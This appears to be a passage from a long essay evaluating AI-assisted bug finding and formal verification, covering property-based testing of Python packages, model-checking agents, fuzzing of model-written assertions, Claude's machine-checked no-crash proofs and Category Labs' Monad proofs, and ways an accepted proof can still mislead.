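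These results don't show that proof works better than code review on checkers, because neither Faisal nor Antipov reports how code review did on the compiler or the verifier. It might have found many of the same bugs. In the same study, code review found vulnerabilities in two other systems. CVE-2026-43783, in a macOS helper program, could give any local user full control of the machine. Apple has fixed it and attributes it to a race condition, a bug in which the outcome depends on timing. CVE-2026-11835, in an open-source security module for chips called Caliptra, could let an attacker replace firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) after Caliptra had checked it but before the device loaded it. The developers have fixed that too.

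## What happens when a model writes the properties and a tool searches for violations?

In an informal proof, the model both makes the claims and checks them. If it writes the claims in a form that a conventional tool can run, the tool can search for counterexamples, which reduces the need to trust the model's reasoning. But a counterexample may not be a real bug, because the programmers may never have intended the claim to hold, or the program may never receive that input.

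### Hypothesis tests for 100 Python packages

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 popular Python packages. They chose 30 by hand and drew 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. For each of 933 modules, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote them as Hypothesis tests and ran them. If a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or the test was at fault. If a test passed, it had to check that the test was meaningful. In one run, it noticed that a test had passed only because it had wrapped the whole test in code that caught every error. Without the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

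The agent wrote 984 bug reports, at an average cost of $5.56 each. The best one concerns NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. The function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which has no negative values. Random numbers are hard to test in the ordinary way because there is no single right answer to compare them with. The agent instead tested the property that no sample is negative, and Hypothesis found settings for which some samples were.

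The cause was catastrophic cancellation, a loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers. For example, a computer that keeps seven significant digits rounds numbers near 10,000 to the nearest 0.01. If two of these numbers truly differ by 0.003, rounding errors from earlier steps can outweigh that difference, and the computed result can be negative. A proof that treated the values as exact real numbers would have missed this, much as Bentley's proof missed the overflow. The property-based test caught it because it ran the real program with the machine's arithmetic.

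The agent's suggested repair was wrong. Maaz and colleagues traced the cause themselves and rewrote the calculation, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. NumPy's maintainers merged the change.

The maintainers of python-dateutil rejected the report about Easter dates that weren't Sundays, although its counterexamples were just as reproducible. The dates probably weren't Sundays because the function returns a date in the Julian calendar, while Python works out weekdays by the Gregorian one. Orthodox Easter in 2024 fell on Sunday, May 5, which is April 22 in the Julian calendar. Python treats April 22, 2024 as a Gregorian date, which was a Monday. The maintainers did agree that this was confusing.

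The agent made a similar mistake with `LookupDict`, a class in the web library requests. The name suggests that the class behaves like Python's built-in dictionary, so the agent tested for that and found that it doesn't. Someone had made the same complaint in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that the class was never meant to behave that way. A maintainer couldn't say the same about negative Wald samples, because the definition of the distribution rules them out.

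Maaz and colleagues submitted five findings to the packages' developers. Three led to merged patches, one patch was still awaiting a decision when they wrote, and the Easter report failed. Apart from the NumPy fix, the merged patches fixed simple faults. One function that should have split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly, and another left a closing parenthesis out of its output. Anyone who looked closely at the output would probably have noticed either fault, so they are weaker evidence than the NumPy bug of what this method can find in well-tested code.

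### How many of the 984 reports are right?

Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports. They judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be both valid and worth reporting. If the 50 were a random sample of all 984, the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid reports would be 42% to 70%, or about 410 to 690 reports.

According to the paper, Maaz and colleagues drew the 50 reports at random, but only from the 80% that Claude had scored highest on a rubric for removing clear false alarms. (In a later account for Anthropic, they write less precisely that they "manually selected" the 50.) The estimate therefore covers only about 790 reports, of which roughly 330 to 550 would be valid. The remaining 200 or so presumably include fewer real bugs. If they include none, the cost per valid bug rises from the published $9.93 to about $12.40, which is still cheap.

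Disagreement about what counts as valid is a bigger worry. Before discussing their verdicts, the two reviewers had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled their differences, but neither was a maintainer of the packages, and the statistical range does not account for this uncertainty about validity.

Claude also scored every report out of 15 on a revised rubric, and 21 reports got full marks. Of these, 18 (86%) were valid and 17 (81%) were both valid and worth reporting. With so few reports, the true share of valid ones could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%. The ranking gives maintainers a short list of mostly valid reports, but it leaves out hundreds of others that are probably valid too.

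### Searching all inputs instead of a sample

A bounded model checker can find violations that generated inputs miss, because it doesn't rely on a sample. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a function in s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of a protocol for sending data over the internet. The function calculates how many bytes of data fit in the space left in a packet. The calculation is awkward because the packet must also record the length of the data, and a larger length takes more bytes to record.

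The developers stated one property and gave it to both a fuzzer and Kani, Amazon Web Services' model checker for Rust. The fuzzer ran 16,777,216 inputs in a little over ten minutes without finding a violation, while Kani found one in 20 seconds. The failure occurs near the point where the length grows from one byte to two, which random inputs rarely reach.

Long loops are a problem for this kind of search. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers can take 93 passes through its loop, and Kani hadn't finished checking them after an hour. When the researchers supplied a loop invariant, Kani needed to check only that one pass preserves it, and finished in about half a second. But they proved only that the answer is positive, because the solver couldn't complete the last step in showing that the answer divides both numbers.

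Delmas and colleagues also report six previously unknown bugs in Hifitime, a time-handling library used in a Moon landing mission. These bugs are a useful reference point, but both people and models contributed to finding them. The library's author wrote the first 11 checks in 2022 and 2023, and these tested only whether operations could panic (stop with an error). A function's contract consists of preconditions, which its callers must satisfy, and postconditions, which the function must then guarantee. The researchers later used an AI coding assistant to help add contracts, including postconditions for 84 functions.

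The researchers link the six bugs to this later work in their abstract. But one of the six is an overflow in `normalize()`, where the author's early checks had already found an overflow, possibly the same one. The total therefore doesn't show how many bugs a model finds by itself. Specialists who build model checkers also guided the work, and most projects don't have such people.

### Letting a model write the contracts

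*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has models write the contracts for whole programs. In its system, BMC-Agent, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6) reads a function and the code that calls it, then writes down what the function seems to require and guarantee. A model checker, usually CBMC for C programs, searches that function for a violation. To keep the search small, BMC-Agent can replace the functions that the checked function calls with stand-ins that may return anything those functions' contracts allow.

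Having a model write the properties helps when a program is too large for the tool to search whole. On 29 tasks from Linux device drivers, each with a reachable error, CBMC alone reached 10 of the errors, and BMC-Agent, using the same CBMC, reached 18. On 27 smaller tasks from an Amazon library, the two scored the same.

The drawback is that the checker may choose inputs that the function never receives. If it examined the midpoint line of Bloch's binary search by itself, it might set low to −2,000,000,000 and high to −1,000,000,000 and report an overflow. Adding those values does overflow, but low is never negative in a binary search, so the counterexample is spurious.

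BMC-Agent checks each counterexample in four stages. The first two look for a chain of calls by which the real program could produce the counterexample's input. Next, a model writes a small test program that follows the chain, and BMC-Agent runs it to see whether the fault occurs. Finally, a model reads the evidence and the surrounding code to judge whether the situation could arise in the deployed system. For example, it might reject a counterexample that depends on an impossible hardware state.

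If a counterexample is spurious, a model can tighten the contract to exclude it and run the checker again. For the midpoint, it could add the precondition that low and high are never negative. This is risky because the model could also add the precondition that low + high fits in 32 bits, which would remove the warning but hide Bloch's bug. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check that the callers it knows about already satisfy a new precondition. In one run of 611 refinement steps, it rejected 95 proposed changes.

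### How well the sorting works

That run covered 600 functions of VibeOS, a small operating system that people wrote with a lot of help from language models. The checker produced 3,670 raw counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups and then cut to 43 reports. Sun and colleagues read the source code and confirmed 21 of the 43 as bugs. The sorting removes a lot of noise, but about half of the remaining reports are still doubtful. This seems to conflict with the claim on the project's website, AProver, that "no false alarm ships".

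A fault in a test program can also be misleading. VibeOS has a function, `calloc`, that reserves memory for a given number of items of a given size. It multiplies the two without checking for overflow. A request for 2^32 items of 2^32 bytes each needs 2^64 bytes, which wraps around to zero, so the caller gets far too little memory. The bug is real, and someone had independently reported it. But in one of the researchers' case studies, the test program asked for 2^63 items of zero bytes each. The correct total there is zero, and nothing overflows. The crash came when the test program tried to use the empty block as if it held 2^63 items. BMC-Agent reached the right verdict on evidence that didn't support it. (With overflow checks switched on, CBMC produced a genuine example, 2^63 items of two bytes each.)

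Sun and colleagues compared BMC-Agent with FM-Agent, a system in which the language model itself reasons from what holds before a piece of code to what must hold after it, which is closer to an informal proof. On VibeOS, FM-Agent produced 120 reports, and the researchers confirmed 20 of them. The two systems found nearly the same number of bugs, but a reader would have had to reject 100 of FM-Agent's reports, compared with 22 of BMC-Agent's.

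FM-Agent and BMC-Agent found mostly different bugs, with only four functions in common. In six of FM-Agent's bugs, a function doesn't do what it is supposed to do, such as a sound routine that reports success after part of its work has failed. BMC-Agent found none of these. Nearly all its findings were numerical errors and bad memory accesses, which a model checker can recognize without knowing much about the program's purpose. The comparison covers one program, but it suggests that the gain in precision may come partly from looking for easier kinds of bugs.

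Sun and colleagues also tested BMC-Agent on 47 of the functions with parts removed, to see what each part contributed. The full system found 11 confirmed bugs. Without the final judgment about realism, it found one, because that judgment also guides the repair of bad contracts. The test somewhat favours the full system, since the researchers counted only bugs it had already found.

### Fifty-seven defects or sixty-eight

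VibeOS is new code, but AProver lists 57 confirmed memory-safety defects in ten mature open-source projects. None had been fixed when the researchers found them. The largest group, 31, is in u-boot, which starts up a device and loads its operating system. The researchers reproduced 56 of the 57 with sanitizers.

The November 2026 version of the paper gives 68 defects in 11 projects. The two lists differ as follows:

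| Project | Website | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| u-boot | 31 | 32 |
| gpac (multimedia tools) | 9 | 10 |
| adplug (plays old computer music) | 1 | 3 |
| Claude's C Compiler | not listed | 7 |
| Seven other projects | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 57 | 68 |

Language models wrote most of Claude's C Compiler, and it is too new to count as mature, so the updated figure for older software is 61. Of these, 51 are in six projects that OSS-Fuzz, a free service from Google, fuzzes continuously. Like the bugs Anthropic found in heavily fuzzed projects, they suggest that memory errors can remain even after a lot of fuzzing. But u-boot accounts for more than half of them, so the total is limited evidence about mature software in general.

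A sanitizer report shows that a memory error happened in the test program, but the real program may never call the function that way, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Acceptance by maintainers is therefore stronger evidence. The maintainers of jq, a tool for processing JSON data, accepted two of the defects as security advisories and fixed both in version 1.8.2. Most of the others were still in private disclosure when the website listed the 57, so outsiders couldn't check them.

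The researchers also proposed 42 fixes for Linux drivers based on BMC-Agent's findings, separate from the 68 defects. By November 23, 2026, the kernel's maintainers had merged 14. Many of these concern a driver that leaves a clock or power setting in the wrong state after failing to suspend. These are closer to logic bugs than to memory errors, so BMC-Agent isn't as limited as the results on VibeOS might suggest.

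### Fuzzing a model's reasons for calling code safe

An agent missed the colour-format bug in the image-processing library Little CMS after judging that the check looked sensible. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to motivate its system. Whenever the agent judges code secure, it must write the assumption behind that judgment as an assertion, a line of code that raises an alarm if a condition is false. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail.

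For Little CMS, the assertion was that the two channel counts are equal, and the fuzzer found an input with 13 channels on one side and one on the other. The resulting memory error happens much later, in a different function, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes gets no feedback as it gets closer to the bug. The assertion fails as soon as the counts differ. For some numerical assertions, the fuzzer also receives a measure of how close an input is to violating them. If the assertion is that a length stays below a maximum, inputs that bring the length closer to the maximum count as progress.

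When an assertion fails, the model has to decide whether the code, the assertion, or both are wrong. Both were wrong in the case of gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. The model wrote an assertion that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of the array that stores them. A malformed packet could violate the assertion and make gpsd access memory beyond the array. The maintainers first limited the count in a single loop, but the assertion could still fail because about ten drivers copied the number straight from incoming packets. The maintainers corrected those drivers over the next four months. They then found that one type of receiver can legitimately report up to 230 satellites, which meant the asserted limit was too low, and they enlarged the array.

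*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes most of the inferred invariants as shallow and local, such as limits on integers and array sizes. It also warns that if a model is wrong about how a component works, its assertions will contain the same error.

### Do the assertions help?

Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which audits a program without this structure. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 39 vulnerabilities that organizers of a US government competition had planted in well-known projects, Code-Augur found 33 and Claude Code found 32. On 24 recent real vulnerabilities, Code-Augur found 8 and Claude Code found 10. Neither difference is strong evidence that one tool finds more vulnerabilities than the other.

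Code-Augur found more bugs outside the two benchmarks, 76 against Claude Code's 38, but these totals depend heavily on two programs. Four versions of gpsd accounted for 37 of Code-Augur's bugs, and the same bug may appear in more than one version. Assimp, a library for loading 3D models, accounted for 24 of Claude Code's. Without these two programs, Code-Augur still leads by 35 to 14. Code-Augur also cost about $45 per audit against Claude Code's $16, so a fairer comparison would have given Claude Code nearly three attempts for each of Code-Augur's.

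The researchers recorded how Code-Augur first found each bug, known or new. Of 117 findings with Claude, 54 came from code review, 45 from broken assertions and 18 from ordinary crashes during fuzzing. Code review was the most productive method, as it was in Anthropic's blind trials, although its lead in those trials was too small to rely on. The assertions appear to add a good deal to code review, but these figures don't show how many of the 45 bugs code review would have found if it had run longer.

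Luo and colleagues then ran Code-Augur on widely used software and reported 22 new vulnerabilities in seven projects, half of them in gpsd. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 16 of the 22 by the time of the paper. Some are logic bugs that no sanitizer would detect. For example, in chisel, a tool for tunnelling network traffic, a user who had already connected could bypass the rules on which addresses they may reach. The researchers checked each finding by hand, reading the code and judging whether the behaviour went against the developers' intentions.

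### Who should judge a counterexample?

All these systems at some point rely on a model to decide whether a counterexample is a real bug. *Beyond QASecClaw* (Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen, 2026) tested this kind of judgment and got poor results. It used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, for nearly all the work and a 1.5-billion-parameter version for one comparison.

In one experiment, the researchers took 20 short Java programs that crash by using a reference that points to nothing. For each program, the model received a valid counterexample and five misleading reports that seemed to show the program was safe. A misleading report might come from a search that excluded the input that causes the crash. The model was supposed to accept evidence that applied to the program and reject evidence that didn't. It accepted at most 3% of the misleading reports, but it also rejected 70%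 to 100% of the valid counterexamples, depending on the setting. In the answers the researchers inspected, the model rejected a counterexample because the program still contained the bug, which is what a counterexample is supposed to show.

A short script classified every case correctly by comparing the recorded inputs and program versions. The researchers designed it for the kinds of mismatch they had introduced, so it wouldn't do as well on other kinds.

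In another experiment, the model had to classify 32 Java programs by whether a stated property held in each. When it was given a model checker's output, its average number of correct answers rose from 12.7 to 22, but its wrong answers rose from one to seven. A fixed rule did better, with 26 correct answers, no wrong ones and six undecided. It accepted a counterexample only if the failure happened again when the program ran. This gave it an advantage, because the model did not have the result of that run.

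Al Mamun and colleagues also asked the model to find three known bugs in a Java library by writing tests, and it found none. This is weak evidence against the model, because their test system couldn't express one of the three bugs, and 180 tests they generated without a model found nothing either.

These models are far weaker than the ones used in BMC-Agent and Code-Augur, so their failure rates don't apply to those systems. But stronger models also misjudge counterexamples, as BMC-Agent's 22 unconfirmed reports suggest. It seems sensible to rerun the program to settle whatever a rerun can, but that won't resolve disputes about what the program should do. For example, rerunning python-dateutil's Easter function would return the same Monday without showing whether that result is a bug.

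## What do machine-checked proofs find?

A proof checker leaves less to the model's judgement because it normally rejects proofs based on a misreading of the program. In October 2026, Anthropic published results from using machine-checked proofs on existing software. It worked with Theorem, a start-up that VentureBeat says combines formal verification with AI models trained to write and check proofs. Claude proved that 239 test programs for 123 open-source libraries can't crash on any input below a set size. The proofs come to about 180 million lines of code for the proof checker Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

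### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Before anyone can fuzz a library, someone has to write a short program that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library. For an XML parser, the program would hand over the bytes as if they were a document. A library can have several of these programs, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) calls entry points. Turning one into a theorem works roughly like this:

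1. A variable replaces the fuzzer's generated inputs. It stands for any sequence of bytes shorter than 64 MB.
2. The failures that a fuzzer watches for determine the conclusion, which is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
3. A compiler turns the entry point and the library into a single program for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The theorem is about that program.
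4. A formal model defines what the instructions do and how Linux responds to the program.
5. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel, the part of Rocq that checks proofs, accepts or rejects it.

The theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on every input shorter than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a noticeable fraction of them. The proof covers them all by using invariants that hold whatever bytes the input contains.

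OpenNET reports converting fuzz tests into specifications automatically. This saves people from writing specifications, but the theorem then rules out only the failures that the fuzz test could already recognize, so the vote counter that counts some ballots twice would pass.

The exception is a fuzz test that contains assertions. Suppose a fuzz test for a compression library compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original. The theorem would then be that compression never loses data, which is a rule about the program's purpose.

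Claude also proved some properties much stronger than not crashing. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the format. Another, checked with Verus, the verifier Crichton used for his bitset, shows that a new interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust, follows the semantics of CPython, the standard Python implementation. The project then ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET says the differences in the remaining 850 or so programs were known edge cases. This comparison was useful even after the proof, because a proof can't show that a written description of CPython matches CPython itself.

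### Why the proofs are about compiled code

A proof about a library's source code is useful only if the compiler translates that code correctly and the prover has an accurate model of the programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that verifying the compiled program leaves much less to trust, because compiler bugs don't undermine the proof and a complete model of the instructions is smaller than one of the source language. The same instruction model also covers programs from many languages and compilers.

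The drawback is that the theorem applies to only one compiled version, and a compiler produces different instructions for the x86 processors that most servers use. Fixing a bug in the C source will usually help both versions, but the guarantee doesn't carry over. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. At the end of October 2026, his firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced what they believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete x86 Linux program of this kind.

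Google has done similar work on the instructions that most phones use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The properties proved are much closer to what users care about. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. A fuzz test couldn't supply a specification for that, so an agent wrote one with guidance from people. The agents' 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules whose correctness the checker can't verify. Those lines are a small fraction of the total, but still a lot for people to review.

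### Hundreds of bugs and one public record

If a program can crash on some input below 64 MB, the theorem is false and Claude can't prove it. Claude then has to find the bug, patch the code and prove the theorem for the patched version. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. That is more than one per library on average.

A proof finished after a patch doesn't apply to the release that people already have installed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove. So the 239 are successes from a larger set of attempts, and an unproved target may contain an undiscovered bug or may just be hard to prove.

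OpenNET identifies only one of the hundreds of bugs by number, CVE-2026-56132 in the XML parser libexpat. An XML document can contain rules about how its elements nest, and can bring in more rules from another file. libexpat reads that file with a second parser that shares some data with the first. MITRE's *CVE-2026-56132* (2026) says that libexpat mishandled the resizing of a shared array, so it could write past the end of a block of memory. The developers fixed this in version 2.8.2.

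A proof should expose this sort of bug, because proving a write safe requires showing that the array is large enough for the current depth of nesting. That might be easy to show for one parser, but it stops being true once another parser can resize the same array. To trigger the bug, a fuzzer would have to produce two deeply nested pieces of XML, with different depths, that interact in the right way.

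It's less clear that a proof did expose this bug. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-X3EB6DN3 · libexpat/libexpat* credits the discovery to Claude Mythos Preview, and MITRE published its record of the bug on June 19, 2026, four months before the proofs were announced. EconoTimes reports that the proof project took a few weeks, so unless it took place in the spring, someone already knew about the bug when Claude tried to prove libexpat safe. In that case, the proof attempt may have found the bug again, which would still show that proofs can find such bugs but wouldn't be a new discovery.

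Claude and a security research firm both rated the libexpat bug high severity, while the library's maintainer rated it medium. The hundreds of other bugs may vary much more in severity. An assertion that fails on a strange input counts against the theorem just as a memory error does. A mistake in the test program would too, since the theorem covers the test program and the library together.

### What 180 million lines cost

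Claude's proofs are very long for what they show. Each of the 239 entry points needed about 750,000 lines of proof on average. OpenNET reports around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines for every line of C, which usually becomes several instructions. It also established much more, namely that the kernel does what its specification requires.

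Proof length was a good measure of effort when people wrote the proofs, but it is a poor one now. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because the proof assistant's kernel checks them. People need to review only the specifications and the models of RISC-V and Linux.

The project seems to have saved a great deal of human time. Even if all 15 people who signed Anthropic's post had worked on nothing else for two months, they would have spent two and a half person-years, a tenth of what seL4 took. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the seL4 figure includes building the kernel, the "few weeks" may leave out time people had already spent on the models, and computing costs aren't counted. But the project also covered 123 libraries rather than a single program like seL4.

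### Where the theorem stops

The guarantee holds only for single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, so a theorem of this kind couldn't have ruled out SQLite's data race.

Each program is also static, with all its code in one file, whereas many real programs load shared libraries when they start. The model gives the program a fixed amount of memory. On a real machine with less free memory, a request for memory could fail where it would succeed in the model, and the program would then run error-handling code that the proof might not cover. OpenNET adds that the proofs don't cover hardware that misbehaves.

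Perhaps the most important limit is the entry point, because the theorem covers only the ways the test program uses the library. If the test program for an image library only decodes images, the theorem doesn't cover the code that saves them or any option that the test program never switches on. "Claude verified this library" would therefore be a misleading summary.

The 64 MB limit is large enough for most purposes, but it would hide the bug in Bloch's binary search. A list of 32-bit integers that fits in 64 MB has about 16 million entries, so low and high can add up to at most about 32 million, far below the 2.1 billion at which the sum overflows. A theorem that the program never crashes under that limit would therefore be true, and Rocq would accept the proof even though the bug was still in the code.

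### Proofs against reviews at Category Labs

Claude's proofs don't show whether an ordinary code review would have found the same bugs with less effort. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of the Monad blockchain, compared proof with code review on four of its own bugs. Monad is new, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about mature software.

Category Labs set out to prove the fee rule mentioned earlier, that the sender of every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. This is hard to guarantee on Monad, which accepts transactions before running earlier ones, using account balances that are about three blocks out of date. Suppose Alice had 50 coins three blocks ago and has since spent them all. The network could still accept a transaction whose fees she can't pay, which would halt the chain. Monad therefore reserves 10 coins in each account for fees. With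 some exceptions, it cancels any transaction that would spend the reserve on something else.

In July 2025, before anyone had written the code, people at Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving the rule in Rocq for a model of the design. While doing so, they noticed that the design checked only the balance of the transaction's sender. If Alice had let a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, act for her account, a transaction from Bob could trigger that contract and empty her account, including the reserve, without failing the check.

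Category Labs concedes that the bug was simple and that a careful review might have caught it. But Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug when Category Labs gave it the same design document in June 2026. Claude did find a subtler bug in the document, which people had already found twice, first by reading and then through the proof.

| Bug | How it first came to light | Review by a model | Model with a formal proof or specification |
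|---|---|---|---|
| The design checks only the sender's balance | People writing a Rocq proof | Opus 4.8 missed it | No trial |
| After a user raises the reserve, the network accepts some transactions that can't pay | Formal verification of the design | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found it; Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it | GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it |
| The code relies on a balance that may have changed | A crash on a test network | Opus 4.8 missed it | Opus 4.8 missed it, then found it |
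| The code reads from one array into the next | A proof about the C++ code | Opus 4.8 missed it | No trial |

The bug that crashed a machine on the test network came from running transactions in parallel. To save time, Monad runs a transaction using a guess about the current balances and checks afterwards that the guess was good enough. If Alice sends one coin, it doesn't matter whether she has 100 coins or 99, so Monad records only that she needs at least one. The new reserve check depended on the exact balance but didn't record that, so Monad could keep a result based on the wrong balance. The flaw appeared only when transactions overlapped in particular ways, and the other machines kept running.

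Category Labs had proved its model correct but hadn't yet proved that the code matched the model, so no proof found this bug. Category Labs says the missing proof would have exposed the error.

The company later gave Claude a formal specification of the function and asked for a detailed proof in ordinary mathematical language. Claude produced a bogus proof and missed the bug. When the researchers then asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, it found one. Category Labs reports that this is common, and that agents can spend days trying to prove something false yet find a counterexample almost immediately when asked for one. This is a particular problem for informal correctness proofs, because a reader might believe a bogus proof that Rocq would reject.

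The remaining bug violates the C++ standard. Monad stores data in 32-byte slots, and one function read two neighbouring slots by starting at the first and continuing past its end. C++ doesn't allow a program to reach one array through a pointer into another, even when the two are adjacent in memory, as these slots are. A compiler may assume that this never happens.

To show the danger, Category Labs wrote a small program that stores 123 in the second slot, overwrites it with 0 by writing past the end of the first, and then returns the second slot's value. When compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, the program returned 123 even though the memory contained 0. GCC had assumed that the overwrite couldn't reach the second slot, so it reused the old value. The standard permits this, so it isn't a bug in GCC.

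Nothing suggests that Monad's function ever gave a wrong answer. A proof about its compiled code might well have succeeded if the compiler had left the read unchanged. A proof about the source code finds the mistake before a future compiler exploits it. Each kind of proof can find bugs that the other would miss.

### Was the comparison fair?

Category Labs mostly took bugs that its verification work had found and tested whether models could find them by review, which favours proof. A fair comparison would also take bugs found by review and test whether the proofs caught them. Limited evidence suggests that the proofs would have missed some of these. When Claude looked for the array bug, it found a different bug in a function that nobody had proved anything about.

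The amount of help also differed. A formal specification gives the model the exact rule to check, as in Anthropic's informed trials. For the test-network bug, the researchers already knew about the bug when they supplied the specification, although they describe it as the obvious one to write. Asking for a counterexample also hints that one exists. I can't tell from these trials how much the formal language contributed, because none of them gave Claude the same rule for this function in plain English and asked it to find a violation. They also didn't include a correct version of the code to test whether Claude would invent a counterexample.

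There were also very few trials. In three cases, the same model failed in review and succeeded with a formal proof or specification. If neither approach were better, three such results would all favor the same one a quarter of the time. Category Labs itself warns that the sample is too small for firm conclusions, and that the newer models may have seen some of its earlier proofs in training. Such comparisons can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 needed a proof attempt to find the bug involving a raised reserve, but in June Opus 4.8 found it by review.

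### How much of the work people did

People wrote all of the first proof. Category Labs says language models were much less effective at Rocq then, and that it wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of such a proof and cut the work from four person-weeks to less than one. Nobody has repeated the work to test this estimate.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did a much larger share of the work for the raised reserve. It adapted the earlier model almost automatically, created its own design and proved it sound. But this didn't expose the bug in the company's design. Codex noted that the company's version accepted more transactions, but not that it accepted too many. It found the counterexample only when someone asked for one.

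The proofs about C++ code also depend on BRiCk, a framework that specialists built. It does most of the routine reasoning by conventional means and leaves the harder parts, such as loop invariants, to a person or a model. Category Labs says models have become quite good at these. People still have to decide what to prove, and a proof can miss problems outside the property they choose. For example, an internal review found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. This annoyed users but did not violate the fee rule, so it would not have made the proof of that rule fail.

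## What can still be wrong when a proof is accepted?

A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq reliably establishes that a theorem follows from a particular set of definitions and assumptions. Lean's kernel, the part that has to be correct, is small, and the Lean project hosts independent kernels so that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug (Lean, 2026). But no kernel can check whether the definitions describe a real program or whether the assumptions are true.

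Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean can accept a bogus proof when one assumption fails, namely that a function's compiled code matches its logical definition. Anthropic had announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. Trail of Bits, a security firm, produced one that fits in a screenshot, and Lean 4.33.1 marked it as checked. It relied on a function that cuts a piece out of a string. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, while its compiled code gives the whole original string. The short proof used both results to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

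The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on an extra assumption that whatever the compiled code computes is true. Users can have Lean list this assumption. A second kernel would presumably have accepted the proof too, because the theorem follows from the assumption. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Proofs about software have three further weak points. The definitions may describe a different program from the one people run, the theorem may not express the intended property, and the bug may be in a part of the system that the theorem doesn't cover.

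### Describing the textbook instead of the program

Many proofs are about a model of a program, a formal description that someone has to write. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* says that a research team asked Claude to model Etcd, a data store that keeps copies of its data on several machines. The machines use an algorithm called Raft to agree on the order of changes. Claude wrote the model in TLA+, a language for specifying systems with many interacting parts. The model had valid syntax and a model checker could run it, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd.

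A proof about that description would be a proof about Raft, so it could not find a bug where Etcd's code departs from the paper, which is where we would most expect one. Category Labs ran into the same gap between model and code when its code crashed a test network after it had proved its model correct.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with a benchmark built from eleven real systems. It checks whether a language model's description of a system has valid syntax, runs, conforms to the code, and satisfies the system's invariants. To test conformance, the researchers log what the real system does. In the current version, they split the log into single steps and check whether the description allows each step from the same starting state. The leading language models score near 100% on syntax, but average only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.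 They do well on simple locks and badly on large distributed systems.

Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, contained two typical errors. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by voting, and the real code keeps only each server's latest vote. The description kept old votes too, so it could reach states that the real system never enters, and a checker might report an election bug that ZooKeeper doesn't have. The description also rejected messages from a later voting round, whereas the real code updates its own round number and then handles the message. The description therefore never entered some states that the real code passes through in every election, and a checker would miss any bug in those states.

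These scores are already out of date for the best tools. The same team has since built Specula, a specialized TLA+ agent that gets full marks for conformance and invariants on the current tasks. Full marks still only mean that a specification agrees with the steps the researchers recorded. In one run, the code for a certain lock operation never executed, so the recordings contained no examples of it. The set of systems is also narrow. Five of the seven distributed systems do much the same job of reaching agreement between machines, according to a critical blog review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026).

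### How a false claim becomes provable

Even if the model matches the code, the theorem may not match the intention. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) give an example from school algebra in *FaithformBench*. They changed one number in a correct step of reasoning to produce the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They then gave the false step to Kimina, a small model trained to translate mathematics into Lean.

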